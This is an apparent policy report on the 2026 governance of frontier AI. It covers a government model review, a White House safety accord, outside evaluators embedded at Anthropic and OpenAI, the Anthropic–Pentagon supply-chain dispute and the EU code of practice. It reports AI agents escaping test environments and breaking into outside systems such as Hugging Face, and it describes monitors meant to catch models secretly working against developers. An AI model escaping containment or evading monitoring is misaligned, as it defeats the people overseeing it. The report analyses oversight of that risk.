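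The dispute over Fable suggests that a review framework needs to assess safeguards as well as ability. Nobody disputed that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about how well the safeguards held, and Section 3 has no threshold for that. A mandatory system built on the benchmark could be used to decide which models need a review, but not which ones should pass.

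### A second opinion on the NSA's tests

Under the order, the NSA director helps set the threshold and then decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These are independent organisations that work mainly for one or more government agencies. They already have secure buildings, security-cleared staff and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. The agencies would still make the final decision.

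These centres would be well placed to find technical errors, and they don't depend on AI companies for money because their agreements restrict outside work. But they do depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors, is also the NSA's parent department. A centre might hesitate to accuse such an important client of applying its threshold unfairly. The proposal would therefore be better at catching mistakes than political favouritism, unless the centres could also report to someone else, such as a congressional committee.

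### Whether a company can still refuse

The review is explicitly voluntary under Section 3(c), and the order includes no penalty for not participating. The Center for American Progress argues that it is voluntary in name only, because the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

The sequence of events partly supports this. Officials say they asked Anthropic to pause or withdraw Fable and that it refused. According to Bove, Politico also reported such requests, though Anthropic's statement on the day does not mention them. Commerce then forced the withdrawal. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked.

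OpenAI's reasons for accepting the request can only be inferred. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed the model at the White House in early June, so some cooperation had begun before Anthropic received its letter. OpenAI said that going along with the request was the best route to a broad release within weeks. This suggests that it did not feel free to ignore the request, since it could otherwise have released the model broadly that day.

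The government's motives are less clear. Some people saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. At the time, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

The US government then restricted OpenAI too. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that Anthropic was not being singled out. Amazon's role and the quick settlement also suggest that at least some officials had a real security concern. OpenAI got a request before its launch and Anthropic got an order after its own, but that could be because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic did not. Hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials quicker to issue an order, but no public document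 shows whether it did.

Whatever the motive, the effect on other companies is likely to be similar. A developer considering skipping the review knows that Commerce can force it to withdraw its best model in an afternoon, and that even a successful lawsuit might take months. Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares to the public, a time when such a surprise is especially damaging. The review is probably no longer voluntary in practice for developers with models as capable as Mythos, though companies whose models are well below the threshold have much less to fear.

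This pressure may give the government more models to test, but it could also make companies more careful about what they tell officials. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a partner's product, and within days the product was withdrawn, including from Amazon's cloud service. Another company that finds a jailbreak might now report it only to the developer.

The claim that refusal is no longer possible would look much weaker if a leading developer declined the review and launched its model without trouble. No such case is known, but neither the companies nor the government have to reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman chose to say in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and had found the process "productive", but a company that refused could keep quiet about it, as could the government.

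## The White House safety accord of 2026 and the pledges before it

Before the US government tested or reviewed new models, it asked AI companies for public promises. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. President Trump used the same approach in September 2026, with fewer companies and different promises.

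### The eight commitments of 2023

In two of the commitments, on safety before release, companies promised to red-team new models with help from outside experts and to share information about dangers with one another and with governments. In another two, on security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff and to reward outsiders who reported flaws.

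The other four were about earning the public's trust. Companies would mark sound and images made by AI, publish what their models could and could not do, and study harms to society such as discrimination. They would also use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about the technology.

The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

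### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers only in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

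The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best on marking AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92%. Many got these points only because they had no models that produced sound or images. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

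They did worst on protecting model weights, whether the average is the 17% in the paper's summary or the 23% in its results. The two figures seem to differ because of Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored zero but the results table credits with full marks. A low score here could partly reflect caution, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief.

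Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, more than a year after the original promise. The promise may have made those agreements easier to reach, but government testers got access to the models through the agreements.

The study measures what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score zero for it. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. For example, every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway. Some promises were too vague to test properly. Meta got the point for "protecting children" because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation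 there.

### The four layers of the 2026 accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord with a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments. Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for slower development, but Trump rejected that idea and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

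Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models during training and after release for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways. This layer could catch a model that starts attacking an outside network in the middle of a test.
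2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. A broken monitor raises no alarms, so to the people relying on it, it looks the same as a well-behaved model. Several of Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments, and a team that checked how well those environments were sealed might have found the gap first.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Outsiders may notice a weakness that both internal groups have overlooked, or one that employees know about but hesitate to report.
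4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them. It could catch a problem that staff reported and executives ignored.

The fourth layer addresses a real risk. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee would have helped only if those warnings had reached it and its members had been willing to overrule the executives.

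Large American companies already have a similar system for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees them. The law requires much of that system, and regulators can punish companies that neglect it. The AI accord has no penalties and, as Business Standard points out, no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may write a common method themselves.

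The accord does not require anyone to publish the outside evaluator's results. The evaluator reports to the board committee, so a company could receive a damning assessment and keep it secret without violating the accord.

### What changed from 2023

All six companies except Musk's xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord.

| 2023 commitment | Counterpart in the 2026 accord |
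|---|---|
| Red-team new models, using inside and outside testers | Continuous monitoring, with an outside check on whether it works |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | Regular meetings between companies, but no promise to inform governments |
| Protect model weights | None |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | None |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | None |
| Publish models' abilities and limits | None |
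| Study harms to society | None |
| Use AI on major problems and teach people about it | None |

The accord therefore drops six of the eight subjects, including weight security, where the companies had shown the least progress. It keeps information sharing and testing. Its terms on information sharing are weaker because they leave out governments, but its terms on testing are stronger. The 2023 promise of thorough red-teaming applied to major public releases, while the accord also covers training. This matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. An outside evaluator also has a broader job than a red-teamer, who tries to make a model misbehave, because the evaluator must find out whether the company would notice the misbehavior.

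Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suit the companies making them and let the public check the results. The accord does somewhat better than the 2023 commitments on the first two. Whether a company has a board committee is easier to judge than whether it is "protecting children", though the term "robust" controls is vague and the accord doesn't explain what makes an evaluator independent. The pledges also suit the signatories better, since most of them train frontier models. The accord is weaker on public checking, because the 2023 commitments at least included a promise to publish.

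Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg thought it was a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that coordinates federal AI policy. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

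Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026), but Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he helped set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The other leaders Trump named were:

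- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Counted from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Under its charter, the group will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

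Neither task involves checking whether the six companies keep to the accord. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness, since nobody in government had the job of monitoring them. Clayton has also stated a different priority, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and arguing that leading in AI would make its dangers easier to handle.

So far the government has contributed little to the accord apart from bringing the executives together and adding the president's signature. A company could perhaps ask CAISI to be its outside evaluator, though the four layers don't require it. CAISI can draw on classified knowledge that private evaluators normally lack.

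### METR's staff at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR access similar to that of its own staff. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The six have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exceptions to this access: customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, or internal design. Otherwise Anthropic's employees can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

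METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information.

These terms followed some hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

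METR is the only organisation in the top level of a three-level system. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle level get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But a regulator sends examiners whether or not the bank wants them, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objects to the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says big banks get whole teams of examiners and have been examined for decades, whereas six people would struggle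 even to read everything a frontier company produces.

METR's earlier experience at OpenAI supports Krell. After OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The team at Anthropic is larger and has more time, but it has a whole company to examine.

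### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the different job each one has, and Mother Jones reports limits on what the assessors can see or do.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it can speak to |
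| METR | The behaviour and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed for such work |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | It can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

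Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. The blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how much the removals weaken its case.

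The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an employee warned Apollo about a problem, Apollo might be able to publish only a hint of it.

Altman had promised on 12 September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the agreements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Interviews are valuable because employees can tell an outsider what to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards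 exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

That defence is reasonable for a first attempt, and six full-time outsiders from Apollo will see far more than the public will. But Anthropic had announced broader access for METR a month earlier, so OpenAI cannot blame the limits entirely on a lack of standards.

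### Whether the accord led to these arrangements

Both companies were moving towards outside evaluation before they signed the accord. Anthropic began building its three levels of access in 2025, and in May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. The idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies came from an essay Amodei published in September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Seventeen days before the signing, Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. Anthropic would therefore probably have made its arrangement with METR without the accord.

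OpenAI's case is less clear, because it wrote that the new assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord, which suggests the accord was one reason among several. OpenAI had already tried a similar assessment from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. They found flaws that OpenAI says it has since fixed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

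Apollo's right to discuss redactions is a clear improvement on those terms. The accord contains no provision on redactions. It may still have helped bring about this right, but so may Anthropic's example and the criticism that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to offer less than Altman promised. When the company announced the four assessors, it mentioned the accord but not his promise, which thezvi takes as a sign that it is backing away from that stronger commitment. The accord requires only an independent evaluator, so OpenAI can plausibly meet it without giving anyone employee-level access.

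### Do pledges work?

Supporters of pledges can point to their speed. The six companies signed the accord within three months of the Hugging Face break-in. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Congress has still not passed a law broadly regulating AI. But it is less clear how quickly the companies have acted on the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described their outside evaluators. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made the same promise, but the accord doesn't require them to disclose whether they have kept it.

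Pledges are also flexible, which helps when nobody knows the best approach. Anthropic is giving one evaluator wide access, and OpenAI is giving four evaluators narrower tasks. In a year or two, the published reports may show which approach finds more problems. A law passed this autumn might have required every company to use the worse one. The drawback is that each company decides how strict to be with itself, and OpenAI set different terms for each of its evaluators.

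A third argument is that promises can later become law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, includes the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a national system, and the accord suggests that its four layers might one day become legal requirements. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, but more than three years later no broad federal law has. States have moved faster, and Anthropic now has a separate safety framework for complying with SB 53, a California AI law, alongside the voluntary policy it first published in 2023. It is hard to know whether the earlier promises made such laws easier to pass.

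Promises can also take the place of law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A politician who believes that has less reason to vote for a law requiring the same checks.

The main argument against pledges is that companies can break them without consequence. That is largely true of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that most of the companies protected their model weights as promised, and the commitments carried no penalty for failing to do so. Existing law poses a more serious threat to OpenAI. In the week OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents.

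A broken promise can still damage a company's reputation if outsiders can tell it was broken. Altman's promise of "employee-like access" was specific, and Apollo published its terms, so critics listed the differences within a day or two. They could not have done the same for "robust internal controls", because nobody outside the companies knows what those controls are.

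## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

Anthropic's terms for the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, limited what the government could do, whereas the White House accord contains promises by companies. The terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. The Pentagon demanded an end to these limits, Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the dispute went to court. The two sides disagree over who decides how a government may use a model it has bought.

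### From classified work to an ultimatum

Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks, in June 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history, most of which neither side disputed.

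Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive hacking, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited the two uses that Anthropic later refused to allow.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, exchanged drafts for three months.

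Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Amodei said on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

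At 3:47 pm the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

The talks continued anyway. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft, writing "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal designation the same day.

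### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, which is essentially the wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. But the weapons clause it published applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change that policy, so this limit is weaker than Anthropic's.

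OpenAI put more weight on technical controls. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with safeguards it managed and security-cleared employees involved. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day it won the Pentagon's business, which is a reason to discount his verdict somewhat. Anthropic's written terms were stricter, but OpenAI's may be easier to enforce if its safeguards can block a request.

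### What the designation does

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. It also lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using the supplier's products in that work. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
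|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Final ruling so far | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

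According to Quartz (2026), Congress designed both laws to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law, Section 3252, described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". This helps explain why that law omits the usual steps that give a contractor a chance to respond before being excluded.

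The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered the use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law supported a ban on all business with Anthropic.

The announcement still hurt Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, concerned about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its Pentagon-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made these estimates as a party to the lawsuit, and a court suspended most of the measures within a month. The government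 pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but the suspension was already in force by then.

Trump's ban also applied to agencies that were not involved in the dispute. NNSA, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Claude and sent the company stop-work orders. The court's account does not specify whether the orders covered the classifier.

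### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. Lin (2026) noted that the Pentagon could still switch to another AI supplier if it followed the law.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

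Lin's final ruling, in August, went against the government on almost every claim. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, because it can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but Lin found no evidence that it would.

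Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also found that they had skipped required steps. Under the Pentagon's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. News reports in April said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

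The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under Section 4713, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority focused on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. It based its decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

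According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved them. The California record describes a similar case from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

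Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind.

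The two rulings are compatible on the statutes because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that one designation was retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim against a second designation, which Hegseth had made on the same day over the same dispute.

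The majority's reasoning could affect every AI developer, because all the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could treat an ordinary safeguard as a supply chain risk whenever it wants the function that the safeguard blocks. It would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But the court accepted both findings in Anthropic's case, even though the Pentagon could apparently have ended the contract instead.

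For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work, but other agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

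### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change what the military is allowed to do, but neither can replace Anthropic's management. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are also open to interpretation, so a supplier that enforces them gets a say in military decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The commander of a ship under attack by a swarm of drones would have little time to wait for an answer. If every supplier set its own limits, the military's rules would also depend on which company's model it was using.

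Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product that military missions depend on. Lawfare also sees a real concern about Claude's reliability as a military product, although it considers the designation legally weak.

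Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic understood how its models fail. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law was never written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A promise to stay within the law would not fix either problem. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

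Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is largely a technical question, and its developer has unusually good evidence about it, though the Pentagon runs tests too. If a later model proved reliable enough, this reason for the limit would no longer apply. How far the government may watch its citizens is mainly a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority. But the fact that a practice is legal doesn't necessarily mean Congress has settled that question. Where the law predates the technology, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves much of the choice to the officials who want to use the technology.

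The accountability argument also does not justify everything the government did. A supplier's refusal amounts to a veto only if the buyer has no alternative, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Replacing Claude would have let elected officials set the rules without forcing Anthropic to sell on terms it rejected. The six-month phase-out suggests that switching was not easy, so Anthropic probably had some leverage during that period. That leverage is a good reason for the Pentagon to avoid depending on one supplier, but it does little to justify labelling Anthropic a security risk.

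### What a supplier can see

Anthropic had very little power to enforce the limits it was defending. It cannot read the military's prompts. Claude Gov, the version it makes for national security agencies, has a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit.

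The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike in the Iran war. His uncertainty suggests that Anthropic might not find out if someone broke its terms, though it is not evidence that anyone did. A supplier in this position depends on the military to follow the terms and report any breach, and it could sue only over a violation it learned of.

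A company also risks losing the government's trust when it asks questions about how its technology is used. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. He later explained that an executive had raised the matter with a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials still cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

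Anthropic could instead train Claude to refuse prohibited tasks, which would work even on a network Anthropic cannot monitor. But the D.C. Circuit has now accepted such training as grounds for excluding a supplier. A model also often lacks context about how its output will be used. A request to identify vehicles in a photograph may look the same whether the answer goes to a human analyst or directly to a weapon. For the supplier to learn whether the military had kept to the terms, someone with a security clearance would have to inspect the whole system and have permission to report the result.

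## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

American officials and companies have mostly worked together without a law written for frontier AI. The European Union instead began with a law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. The industry then helped write a code of practice on how to fulfil those duties, an arrangement called co-regulation. A developer can refuse to sign the code, but it must still obey the Act if it offers models in Europe.

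### What the Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, developers that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 a second, so 10,000 of them running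 at 40% of top speed would need about a month:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Developers of these models must also:

- notify the Commission about the model
- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and other attacks

The Act does not specify which tests to run or how safe a model must be. One reason is that lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations, which left the rules on it vague, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Another is that testing methods go out of date quickly, as they have since the o1 tests of 2024.

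The Act therefore lets developers rely on a code of practice until Europe's standards bodies publish a formal standard. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, has to review the code at least every two years.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office started the process in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments took part. Over three rounds the experts considered more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops, according to the European Commission.

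Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Model developers could attend the general sessions like everyone else, but they also had separate workshops with the chairs because, the Commission said, the code was mainly addressed to them. The workshops let the chairs consult people who knew what a proposed test would involve. They also gave developers an extra chance to argue their case, which publishers and campaigners did not have.

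Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the code's three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the Commission missed its original May date and published the final text on 10 July 2025. DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models* notes that rightsholders and developers found it especially hard to agree on copyright. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, applies to models with systemic risk.

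### One requirement through the drafts

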